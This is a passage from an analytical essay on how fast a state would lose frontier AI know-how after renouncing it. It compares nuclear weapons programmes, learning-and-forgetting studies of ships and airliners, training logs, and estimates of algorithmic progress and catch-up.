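MacKenzie and Spinardi did not think a long pause would erase the ability to build nuclear weapons. A later team's most important advantage would be knowing that a bomb can be built. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments doubted this enough to withhold the necessary money. The Soviet Union moved to an all-out effort once the Americans had used the bomb, and it could concentrate on one material and one design instead of several.

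Some of the skills also survive in other industries. Engineers at nuclear power stations know how to handle and machine the same metals, and mining companies and conventional weapons makers both employ specialists in shaped explosions. A country that wanted only a crude weapon might need even less skill, though nobody is known to have tried.

Later teams can also buy machines and software that do what people once had to do by hand. MacKenzie and Spinardi used Iraq to test how far such purchases can replace skilled people. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme began in the mid-1970s, had plenty of money, and bought furnaces, presses, measuring equipment and relevant computer programs from Western companies, but it still had no weapon by 1991. One reason was Israel's bombing of its reactor in 1981. Another was a shortage of skilled people, which the purchases did not fix.

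Many of the people MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed also had an interest in stressing tacit knowledge, since a laboratory's claim that its judgement depends on testing is an argument against a test ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered, as did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the adequacy of their programs. A better reason for caution is that most of the interviewees had worked only on sophisticated modern warheads, which tolerate much less error than simple ones.

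MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the loss of tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a restart and gives others more time to notice it. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) also treats this loss as one part of a larger process, in which a state dismantles the materials, skills and institutions of its weapons complex together. By the same reasoning, forgetting alone would slow a state's return to frontier AI but could not make its renunciation permanent.

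### Weapons laboratories without tests

The United States has twice stopped nuclear testing without closing its laboratories, first in a voluntary moratorium that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during those years their colleagues came to rely more on computer predictions and to believe them more firmly, especially after some senior staff had left. Once testing resumed, an underground test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected one ingredient of many warheads. The documents and programs had survived intact, but the designers had lost, without noticing, their sense of how far to trust them.

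The second break in nuclear testing has lasted since 1992. In Spivey (2020), *The architect of stockpile stewardship*, Victor Reis, who took charge of the Energy Department's weapons work in August 1993, recalls how he developed stockpile stewardship, a programme that maintains ageing warheads using experiments and simulation in place of nuclear tests. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* describes the meeting at which the laboratory directors came to accept the idea. One of them said they could keep the stockpile reliable without testing if they received the same resources as they had for testing. The programme's budget began at $4.5 billion a year and has since passed $8 billion. It paid for the world's most powerful laser and for large machines for studying how warhead parts behave under extreme pressure.

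The US stockpile stewardship programme is the strongest practical reply to the argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore lost nuclear testing, the central activity of their profession, but can still judge whether old warheads work because the government gave them demanding substitutes. These substitutes cost at least as much as the work they replaced, and the programme preserved only the skills that scientists used in it.

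Production skills fared much worse. Time magazine reports that after 1991 the United States stopped designing and building new warheads and let a highly skilled workforce dwindle. When it decided to resume manufacturing three decades later, it spent around $5 billion on the old facilities at Los Alamos, and the laboratory's budget rose by 130 percent in five years, to $4.6 billion. Much of that money was for new buildings and equipment, so not all of it was spent on recovering lost skills. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?*, an account of a meeting of laboratory and plant leaders, still describes the effort as rebuilding capabilities that had largely disappeared. The leaders hoped that digital production methods and AI would make this quicker and cheaper than in the Cold War.

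### The loss and recovery of Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. According to *Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond, 2016), the United States made the W76 from 1978 to 1987. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, began a programme to extend the warhead's life, and its engineers found they could not make Fogbank. The plant had closed and the documentation was missing or incomplete.

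Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes the US Government Accountability Office, which later explained that the agency had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and that almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites the laboratory's own account, published in 2009 in the official Los Alamos *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, that the agency had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of the material by the time it decided to restart production in 2000. The last W76 had left the production line only 13 years earlier, a much shorter gap than the two generations MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

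The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* describes three solutions that the agency tried at once: building a new plant, making small quantities at a temporary site, and looking for a safer substitute that would not need a nuclear test. The new plant cost $50 million, very little for a programme with an annual budget in the billions. Delay was the bigger problem. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* says that the loss of Fogbank seriously delayed the W76 programme. It also introduces the Los Alamos article as an account of how production was re-established, so recovery took at most about nine years from the decision to restart. Production remained fragile even then, and a chemical spill in December 2014 closed one of the buildings for months.

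Both supporters and opponents of new warheads have cited the episode. Some supporters cited the loss as a reason to design replacements that would not depend on forgotten materials. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which hopes for eventual disarmament, takes the recovery as evidence that existing programmes can keep the old warheads safe and reliable. Each side is partly right, since thirteen years were enough to lose the process, but a well-funded organisation with old samples, some records and a strong reason to succeed recovered it.

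Fogbank is also a less pure example of tacit knowledge than its reputation suggests, because some of what the agency lost could have been written down while the plant was running. A state that renounced frontier AI but wanted to keep the option of returning could, at little cost, pay engineers in the first months to document their work before they left. Los Alamos now puts considerable effort into the same task. An issue of its magazine on preserving and sharing knowledge covers its archive and new ways of training people in weapons work (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

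### How economists measure forgetting

Weapons programmes show that know-how can disappear, but not how fast. To estimate the rate, economists have studied factories that make the same large object many times and record the labour used for each one. The hours per unit usually fall as production continues. In the traditional model, hours per unit depend on cumulative output, so a ship built five years ago counts as much as one built last month.

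To allow for forgetting, economists replace cumulative output with a stock of experience that shrinks over time:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is accumulated experience in month t, q(t) is the number of units finished that month, and λ is the share of earlier experience that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, nothing is lost and K is simply cumulative output. The hours needed for one unit, L, are then

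L = A × K^(−b)

where A is a constant and b measures how strongly experience reduces labour.

Suppose λ is 0.96 and a factory makes ten units a month. Its experience levels off at 10/(1 − 0.96), or 250 units, because it then loses as much experience each month as it gains. If production stops at that point, experience falls to 240 units after one month and 153 after a year. The same arithmetic applies to a stock of researchers with steady recruitment, with recruits in place of output.

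Nobody can observe K directly. The economist tries different values of λ, calculates the experience each one implies for every month, and keeps the value that best explains the recorded hours. This only works if output has varied a good deal. With smooth production, a factory that learns fast and forgets a little looks much like one that learns more slowly and forgets nothing. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, gives the example of a 20 percent learning rate without forgetting, which steady data may not distinguish from a 25 percent rate with 5 percent forgetting. (A 20 percent learning rate means that hours per unit fall by 20 percent each time experience doubles.)

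### Ships and airliners

The first well-known estimate came from American shipyards in the Second World War. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, a standard welded cargo vessel, in four years (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). This was the largest production run of any class of ship, and it let economists compare many yards building the same design at different speeds. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded from wartime ship production that production knowledge depreciates rapidly and that cumulative output greatly overstates how long it lasts. Benkard puts this estimate, together with a later one for service franchises, at a λ of 0.75 to 0.85 a month, which leaves only 3 to 14 percent of the original experience after twelve months.

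There are good reasons to doubt that this is a general law. If it were, a laboratory that stopped training models would lose nearly all its know-how within a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to primary records in the National Archives and found much smaller losses, possibly none. With the new data, Thompson could allow for changes in what the yards were building, try other forms of the learning curve and examine labour turnover directly.

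Benkard studied the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner whose annual output swung between 4 and 42 planes with the airline market. Lockheed made 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and Benkard had the direct labour hours for 238. Over the first 112 planes, hours per plane followed what looks like a textbook learning curve, falling to about a sixth of those for the first. They then rose again and were still high at a second peak around plane 181, in March 1980, although Lockheed had far more experience by then.

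Without forgetting, the model cannot explain this rise. Adding λ explained roughly three-quarters of the variation that the traditional model left unexplained. Benkard also found that a 1977 strike, the pace of production and the prices of labour and materials could not account for the rise. A simple regression could still have given a wrong estimate, because Lockheed's costs affected how many planes it sold. He therefore used outside influences on the market, such as oil prices and world GDP, to isolate changes in output that Lockheed's costs did not cause.

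His preferred estimate of λ is 0.96, with a standard error of 0.003. The table shows what each monthly figure means over a year.

| Estimate | Experience kept after a month | After a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships and franchises, as Benkard reports them | 75–85% | 3–14% | 2–4 months |
| Liberty ships, re-estimated by Thompson | up to 100% | up to 100% | no limit if nothing is lost |
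| L-1011, all versions treated as one | 95.2% | 55% | 14 months |
| L-1011, versions treated separately | 96.0% | 61% | 17 months |

The last two rows suggest why the estimates for ships differ so much. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage and a different interior. Benkard found that only about 70 percent of production experience carried over between this version and the older ones, so the first plane of the new type needed around 25 percent more labour than another of the old type would have. Treating both versions as the same plane makes the extra labour of learning to build the new one look like forgetting, which raises the estimated loss. The same problem arises when a shipyard switches to a different vessel, and Thompson's better records made it possible to correct this, among other things.

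Other factors can also be mistaken for the effects of experience. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, the published version of the 1999 paper, Thompson (2001) found that estimates of learning in the shipyards changed once data on capital investment were included, and that the yards had raised productivity partly by letting quality fall. If new equipment and hurried welding explain some of the fall in hours, then experience contributed less than it seemed to, and a later rise in hours need not be evidence of forgetting.

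Some of the difference between the ships and the airliner may also be real. Work on a single L-1011 assembly could take up to four weeks, so workers did not repeat each task often. Lockheed also laid workers off when orders fell and often could not rehire them.

The L-1011 figure deserves the most weight of these estimates. It comes from one factory, but the data cover each plane separately, and output varied enough to reveal any forgetting. But Lockheed never stopped production completely, so the estimate is weak evidence about the third or fifth year of a full halt. Losses might slow once the least stable knowledge has gone, much as Russia's losses of researchers slowed after 1994.

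Ability also falls proportionally less than experience. For the L-1011, b is about 0.63, so losing half the experience raises the hours per plane by 55 percent. After a year without production, Lockheed would have needed about 36 percent more labour for each plane. After five years, it would have had only 9 percent of its experience left and needed nearly five times as much labour. The first L-1011 had taken about six times as much labour as the best one, so Lockheed would have been almost back where it started, though it would still have had the plant and the drawings.

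### People who forget and teams that scatter

None of these estimates shows that any individual forgot anything. If every worker keeps all her skill, but each month 4 percent leave and untrained people take their places, the firm's experience shrinks by 4 percent a month, just as it would if everyone stayed and their skills faded at that rate.

At Lockheed, a contract with the machinists' union made turnover more damaging. Senior workers had the right to move up when a better job became free, and in a layoff they could take the jobs of junior workers below them. One opening could lead to moves in as many as ten positions. Each worker who moved had to learn a new job, and the company could lose what they knew about the old one even though they still worked there.

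The two kinds of loss can be separated in a simple formula. If m is the share of a team's experience lost each year because people leave or change jobs, and f is the share that fades in those who remain, the team keeps

(1 − m)(1 − f)

of its experience after a year. For the L-1011 the result is 61 percent. If m was 20 percent, f must have been about 23 percent, and if m was 39 percent, nobody who stayed lost anything. Benkard's data cannot show which is closer to the truth. He considers it unlikely that an individual's skills would fade by 39 percent a year, but thinks some personal forgetting is plausible because workers repeated their tasks so seldom.

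The 61 percent already includes the people who left, so multiplying it by a separate exit rate for AI researchers would count the same departures twice.

The distinction also affects how a state can recover. Someone whose skills have faded still has her training and knows what good work looks like, so with practice she should regain those skills faster than a beginner could learn them. A new weapons designer took five years to become useful, and a former designer would very likely need less time. If the person has left, the state has to find her and persuade her to return, or train somebody else from the beginning.

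Another problem with a scattered team is that no member knew everything. Britain's bomb programme had over twenty people who had worked in different parts of Los Alamos. Together they could list the components of the American bomb and write a working manual from memory. But none of them knew how to make the crucibles for molten plutonium, because none had done that job, and their general knowledge of the metal was sketchy. The first plans, in 1944, allowed for fewer than 400 staff across all atomic research, including reactors, but by early 1952 more than 1,000 people worked on the weapon alone.

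Teams also judge work together. Young weapons designers took their calculations to senior colleagues, who decided which results to believe, and no design went into production without extensive review. If the senior reviewers leave, the younger designers keep their skills but have nobody to catch their mistakes. A laboratory that keeps half its people could therefore keep much less than half its ability if most of the senior reviewers are among those who leave.

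### How AI development compares

AI development leaves a better record than most of these industries did. Software carries out a training run, so the code, settings and logs record much of the process automatically. Few parts of a run depend on the kind of skill that some steps in weapons plants required, such as noticing a slight change in the look of a metal surface. A state that archived its code and experimental results would start from a much better position than the agency that had to remake Fogbank. The archive would contain less about why a team chose one method over another, or which warning signs it had learned to ignore, and frontier laboratories also have unpublished knowledge of this kind.

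The way AI laboratories learn should also slow their forgetting. Benkard contrasts industries such as aircraft and shipbuilding, where workers improve by repeating a task, with chemicals and semiconductors, where engineers study the output and adjust the process. The only cases of organisational forgetting he could cite came from aircraft, ships and service franchises, all of which rely heavily on labour and have high turnover. AI is closer to semiconductors, because improvements written into the code remain there after the engineers leave.

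The largest training runs are rare, and few people have led one. This makes frontier AI more like weapons design, where several dozen people held the relevant judgement, than like a shipyard with thousands of welders. Losing ten of the people who have led such runs could matter a great deal, and after renunciation there would be no new runs on which to train their successors.

A cap on training compute alone would let researchers stay in practice on smaller models, but they could no longer check predictions from small runs against a very large one. Nuclear weapons designers were in much the same position during the testing moratorium of 1958, when they had plenty of calculations but no tests. AI researchers might likewise become more confident in their predictions just as those predictions became less reliable. A treaty that also restricted research into training methods, like the one Scher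 and colleagues drafted, would remove much of the kind of substitute practice that has kept the weapons laboratories going.

Old experience should be less useful when technology changes faster, though this is strictly obsolescence rather than forgetting. Lockheed avoided significant changes to its production process once the L-1011 was under way, and Benkard reports that industry executives thought even changes meant to improve efficiency could set workers back. AI laboratories, by contrast, change their methods constantly. The two versions of the L-1011 were very similar and built in the same factories, and Benkard treats the 70 percent of experience that carried over between them as an upper limit for what would carry over to a different aircraft.

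AI itself is the hardest factor to judge. Iraq's experience suggests that buying good equipment does not make up for a lack of skilled people. But unlike a furnace, an AI system can read an old codebase, suggest why a run failed and do some of the engineering. If a state may keep using existing models, as Scher and colleagues would allow, it will still have access to part of the skill that only people used to have. This would help most with well-documented tasks, and least with decisions about very large runs, which offer few examples to learn from.

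For researchers who stay together and keep training smaller models, a loss of 5 to 10 percent of their usable know-how a year seems reasonable, which would leave 59 to 77 percent after five years. If they move to unrelated work, 20 to 25 percent a year is more plausible, which would leave 24 to 33 percent after five years. This higher range is close to what the L-1011 figure implies when a fifth of the workforce's experience leaves each year. Both ranges cover only people who remain in the country, so departures would add to the loss. The higher range relies largely on data from a single airliner, and if Thompson is right about the shipyards, it could be much too high.

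## Frontier training know-how and how soon it goes out of date

A team can remember all its methods and still fall behind if the field replaces them. How far it falls behind depends on what its know-how consists of. Frontier laboratories keep most of theirs private, but a few other teams publish nearly everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a report by one such team, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, and comes with the data, code and training logs for six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active at a time. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. Training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, using the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token. That is about twice what the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow.

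### What a training team has to know

Few teams can afford to repeat a run of this size, so they make most decisions beforehand by training small models and extrapolating from the results. One such decision is how much web text, code and mathematics to include in the training data. The Abu Dhabi team based this choice on the test scores it predicted for full-size models rather than the small models' own scores, which led it to rely heavily on web text.

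Another is the batch size, which is how much text the model reads before each update to its parameters. The team first planned 67 million tokens, close to what DeepSeek had used, and tried scaled-down versions on three small models. Halving the batch lowered the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 3 to 5 percent on the training text. On other text, the loss fell by 1.1 percent for one model and 0.4 percent for another, and rose slightly for the third. The team halved the batch anyway. Small tests often give mixed results like this, and someone has to judge which results will hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

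Once the run has started, the engineers have to keep it going. The loss sometimes jumps. The team's software checks for this every 30 minutes and restarts the run from a saved copy if necessary. On 40 occasions the run had to restart from a copy older than the latest one. In one case the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and nearly every restart from the last copy failed again at the same place. Going back 3,500 steps got the run past that point, but more spikes followed, and the software restarted from one later copy over forty times before an earlier one worked. The team deliberately set no limit on repeated restarts, because they alert an engineer, who then decides how far back to go.

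Returning to an earlier point in training can get a model past a loss spike, but it doesn't explain the spike. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's engineers handled about 20 spikes in their 2022 PaLM model this way, going back about 100 steps and skipping the text that had set off the spike. Researchers are still working out the causes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) traces the origin of one slow kind of spike that appears only after prolonged training, even in designs that suppress the fast kinds.

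Later stages of training need other skills. For reinforcement learning, engineers build tasks for the model and a checker that scores its attempts. The Abu Dhabi team trained separate versions of its largest model on search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, then merged them. A training method that works for one model can fail on another. When the team applied its mathematics training to a late version of its smallest model, the model's answers lost their variety, so the team alternated mathematics with coding.

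Engineers also have to judge which results to trust. Partway through one stage, a smaller model's scores on two tests fell by about 28 and 15 points while the loss looked normal, and both scores had recovered by the next check. A nervous team might have stopped the run. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, an engineer who spent a few years at a frontier laboratory, recalls that experiments often succeeded or disappointed for reasons nobody could explain, and that people made critical decisions by intuition under extreme time pressure. This is one person's recollection, but the published logs are consistent with it.

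### A fault the loss did not reveal

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a training failure and its diagnosis in unusual detail. The company, which hosts open models, was training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. For two days and about a trillion tokens, the loss fell as expected. But the team also tested the model at intervals, and it was doing worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same stage, even though it was larger and had better data.

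The engineers had already tested every change to the design and the data, so they suspected the training software. The most obvious remaining difference was that they had split each layer's parameters between two chips, because the new model was too big for one. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice, once with this split and once without it, and the split version was clearly worse. The cause was that both chips had used the same seed to generate their random starting parameters, so the two halves of each layer began with related values when they should have been independent. The team found the fix, a few lines of code, within a day of noticing the poor scores, and then restarted the run from the beginning.

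A state that archived the corrected code would never meet this bug again, but diagnosing it took more than code. The team had the previous model's scores for comparison and a record of what it had already tested, and someone suspected a problem because the new model's scores, though all improving, weren't improving faster. A state can archive the scores and the test record. Hugging Face thinks people learn to spot such problems mainly through practice, and that a team training a model every quarter improves much faster than one training a model every year.

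### Where the know-how resides

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for example in efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition covers training, later refinement and the running of finished models. It includes methods for cleaning or creating data but excludes trained parameters, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

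RAND interviewed and surveyed security and AI experts on how to prevent theft. Its description of where insights are held is equally useful for working out how a state would lose them. Insights exist in code on developers' machines, in internal documents, in conversations and messages, and in the memories of researchers and managers. One training recipe can exist in several of these places. Some insights take a few sentences to explain, while others need tens of thousands of lines of code.

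Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal, since some of the most important ideas are also the simplest. Their simplicity makes them hard to protect but easy to retain. A state could lose nine-tenths of its researchers and still have several people who could explain such an idea on a whiteboard. The ability to run a complicated training system is easier to lose, because the code may survive without anyone who knows how to use it.

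The RAND report also describes each insight as having a shelf life, which depends on how soon a better method replaces it or someone else discovers it independently. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may keep their value for years.

### What lost know-how would cost in compute

A restarting state could make up for weaker methods by using more chips, so one way to price lost know-how is in compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they had an estimate of training compute and a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted the regression

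ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The term δ depends on when the model came out and captures progress that all developers share. The term ν depends on the developer and captures its own methods, data and skill, the "secret sauce" of the title. The rest, ε, is specific to the model.

Ten times more compute raises the left-hand side of the equation by β, estimated at 0.789, and any other advantage converts into compute at the same rate. Shared progress between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, adds 0.692, equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. A developer still using the shared methods of early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute in late 2024 to get the same score.

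Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. OpenAI's estimated advantage was about tenfold, but the margin of error is so wide that it may have had no advantage. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. So experienced teams can't reliably repeat their own best work, and a state that restarts should probably plan for more than one attempt.

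At the frontier, however, compute mattered most. It accounted for 77 percent of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88 percent of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the two. A state that had lost both the 7.5-fold shared progress and a developer's tenfold advantage would need 75 times as much compute to make up for them. That would be very expensive, but the state would also have to match the 5,000-fold increase, which is far larger.

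The data give poor support for concluding that a state could return to the frontier just by buying compute, because they contain only models that someone finished and released. Using 5,000 times more compute without the run collapsing is a large part of the know-how, but in the regression its effect is counted as an effect of compute. A team that bought the chips but no longer knew how to handle unstable runs would not get the average improvement from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a related objection to any mathematical model that multiplies compute by the quality of methods. Many improvements help only in large runs, so the effects of compute and methods can't be cleanly separated.

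Some of what the study counts as a developer's skill may also come from training small models on the output of larger ones, because the count of training compute normally leaves out the larger model. Microsoft's small Phi models relied heavily on such synthetic data. If that explains much of Microsoft's sixtyfold advantage, a state would keep such an advantage only while it had access to a strong model whose output it could train on.

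The benchmark also has limits. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now make up the frontier, because nobody had data on the compute they use while reasoning. The compute figures for leading private models are outsiders' estimates. A test of difficult mathematics gave similar results, with an 11-fold gain from shared progress, but neither it nor the benchmark measures whether a model can complete a day's software work. The 7.5-fold estimate of the shared gain is also less certain than it looks. The paper's estimates put all of that gain before the middle period, which ended in June 2024, and none after.

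### Forgotten methods and replaced methods

If a team forgets how it trained its 2026 model, any restart is delayed while it relearns the methods. If it remembers the methods but they are out of date, it can train the model again, but it will need as much compute as in 2026, while others get the same result with much less. This does little harm to a state that only wants to return to its old level, but a great deal to one that wants to catch up with the current frontier.

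Forgetting and falling out of date also need different remedies. Practicing old methods prevents forgetting but doesn't keep a team current. Reading new papers keeps the team informed, but if it only reads, it will slowly lose the skill of running large experiments.

Practical judgement about training goes out of date faster than the basic design of the models. The 2026 models from Abu Dhabi use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and a version of an optimiser from 2014, so an engineer returning after five years would recognise most of the structure. But in *K2-V2* (2025), the same team's previous model, the vast majority of loss spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. The team then stopped gradually reducing the size of the parameter adjustments, and in the closest comparable model of the next generation only 52 percent of the spikes came that early. Within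 a year, the team's own change had made its earlier experience a misleading guide to when spikes would become rare.

### How fast methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress, usually given as the factor by which it cuts compute needs each year, range from about threefold to 60-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell slightly less than threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of using models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests and estimates about sixfold in its main analysis, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is nearly the same rate. *The least understood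 driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate, 60-fold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty.

The table shows how much compute a state would need, as a multiple of what a current team needs, if it froze its methods and absorbed nothing new. The last three columns assume the yearly rate stays constant. The first row counts only improvements that help equally at every scale.

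| Source of the rate | Yearly factor | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, scale-independent part | 1.09 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 3 | 27 | 240 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 6 | 220 | 7,800 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| MIRI | 60 | 60 | 220,000 | 780 million |

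The estimates vary partly because there is little data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold reduction becomes a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. Analysts discard results like this, but they have few better pairs of models to compare.

The estimates also measure different things. MIRI tracks the cheapest model to reach each capability level, which is often a small model trained using larger ones. Its rate is relevant to a state that wants to regain its old level after others have kept developing AI, but it is a poor guide to how far behind the state would be at the frontier, where there is no larger model to train from.

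Much of the measured progress in AI algorithms may come from using existing methods at larger scale rather than from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer designs directly and found that some improvements grow with scale. In runs of 10^15 operations, the transformer used compute 6 times as efficiently as the design it replaced, and at 3 × 10^16 operations it was 26 times as efficient. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the total gain from this and later changes exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from two changes between 2017 and 2023, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Developers gained more from these two changes as they built larger models, and earlier studies recorded those gains as a steady series of new methods.

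If this is right, a state's methods age much more slowly than the middle rows of the table suggest. The state would already know the ideas that work better at larger scale and could get most of their benefit by using more compute, leaving only the 9 percent a year in the first row. The danger would then be missing the next major idea. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, were arguably another such idea, and Epoch AI cites a roughly tenfold gain from early versions on science and mathematics tests. That makes three major ideas in eight years, so a state that stopped following the field for five years should expect to miss one or two.

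However, the experiments behind this argument were small. They used at most 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to scales five orders of magnitude larger. They also leave out reinforcement learning and rely on other studies for the contribution of better data. Epoch AI thinks better data may be the main source of recent progress, and data methods keep changing.

For a state that absorbs no new know-how, a threefold to tenfold loss in compute efficiency relative to the frontier seems reasonable in the first year. The five-year figures are much less reliable. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have used compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and Epoch AI itself finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models are. A five-year loss in the hundreds or low thousands is more plausible than a 100,000-fold one.

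### What followers can copy

Any state with internet access would absorb some frontier know-how. Frontier methods spread through papers, open models, job changes and imitation, and many laboratories depend on this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. The comparison is useful because a state that has renounced frontier AI would probably have even less compute.

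Developers can copy an advance quickly, and much of what helps them is knowing that it works, as with the atomic bomb. DeepMind announced results from AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, before it explained how the system worked. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a system that scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and it may have used half the compute. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories had their own within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic needed about two weeks.

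AI companies' secrets rarely seem to last long. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders estimate that access to one company's private information is about as useful as seeing all the semi-public information from 2.5 months in the future. They were considering its usefulness for AI safety, not for training models, and Buck is better connected than most outsiders, so a foreign ministry would be further behind. Some secrets have lasted longer. OpenAI kept its reasoning work quiet for about ten months before releasing a model.

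Followers can also train on the output of stronger models. Epoch AI thinks this can save several-fold in compute across a broad range of tasks, and much more on narrow ones. It requires little data. DeepSeek passed on much of its R1 model's ability to smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, and Anthropic's accusations against the Chinese company MiniMax imply that it may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Smaller models lose more of the original's ability. R1 scored 80 percent on a mathematics competition, while versions with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 73 and 29 percent, respectively. The owner of the stronger model can also refuse to sell access to it.

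Epoch AI concludes that all this reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but probably doesn't eliminate it. Leaders also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models, and ideas that both sides have don't change the ratio of their compute. Most notable recent inventions came from laboratories with plenty of compute. A state that renounced frontier AI would also lose researchers, which would put it at a further disadvantage.

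Still, laboratories that keep working and copying have stayed roughly the same distance behind the frontier. If American laboratories lead by about seven months and methods become three to ten times more efficient each year, a follower needs two to four times as much compute for the same result. That multiple stays constant as long as the lag does, but it would grow threefold to tenfold each year for a state whose methods were frozen.

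### Who can use what they read

Most states would fall somewhere between copying everything and copying nothing. If methods improve by a factor g each year and a state absorbs a share a of that progress (measured in logarithms, so that half of a hundredfold gain is tenfold), its disadvantage after t years is

g^((1 − a)t)

With sixfold progress a year and a gap of five years, a state that absorbs none of that progress needs 7,800 times as much compute as a current team. It needs 88 times as much if it absorbs half, six times as much at 80 percent, and about two and a half times as much at 90 percent. The share it absorbs therefore affects the result far more than whether its engineers forget 5 or 10 percent of what they knew.

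Absorbing a method takes more than reading about it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that even a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, and the same applies to a published one. Reports also mostly describe what worked and leave out the failures. Followers therefore still have to do much of their own research. MiniMax and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, although they can read everything the leaders publish and query the leaders' models.

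Judging by Hugging Face's estimates of team size, a few dozen well-chosen engineers could keep a country able to follow the field, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier laboratory. Hugging Face reckons that two or three people with enough compute could carry out the main training of a model like Llama 3 today, and that each additional area, such as images or reinforcement learning, needs a few more. New teams usually start from someone else's working design and change it step by step, as Moonshot did when it based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3, so they inherit years of solved problems.

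Choosing which engineers to keep is the hard part. jhallard describes frontier expertise as divided among many specialities, each with a handful of people who matter most, and thinks that some groups work well together for reasons no one can specify. As of early 2026, Meta's expensive recruits had not returned it to the frontier. A state that kept thirty excellent engineers from thirty different teams might also fall short.

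Newcomers seem to learn quickly when they work alongside experienced colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites evidence that AI companies have been almost doubling their staff each year. Nearly half of their employees have therefore been there for less than a year, yet these companies still produce frontier models. Some recruits bring experience from rivals, and many don't work on training. But the growth suggests that as long as a small core of experienced staff remains, it can pass on its know-how to a much larger group.

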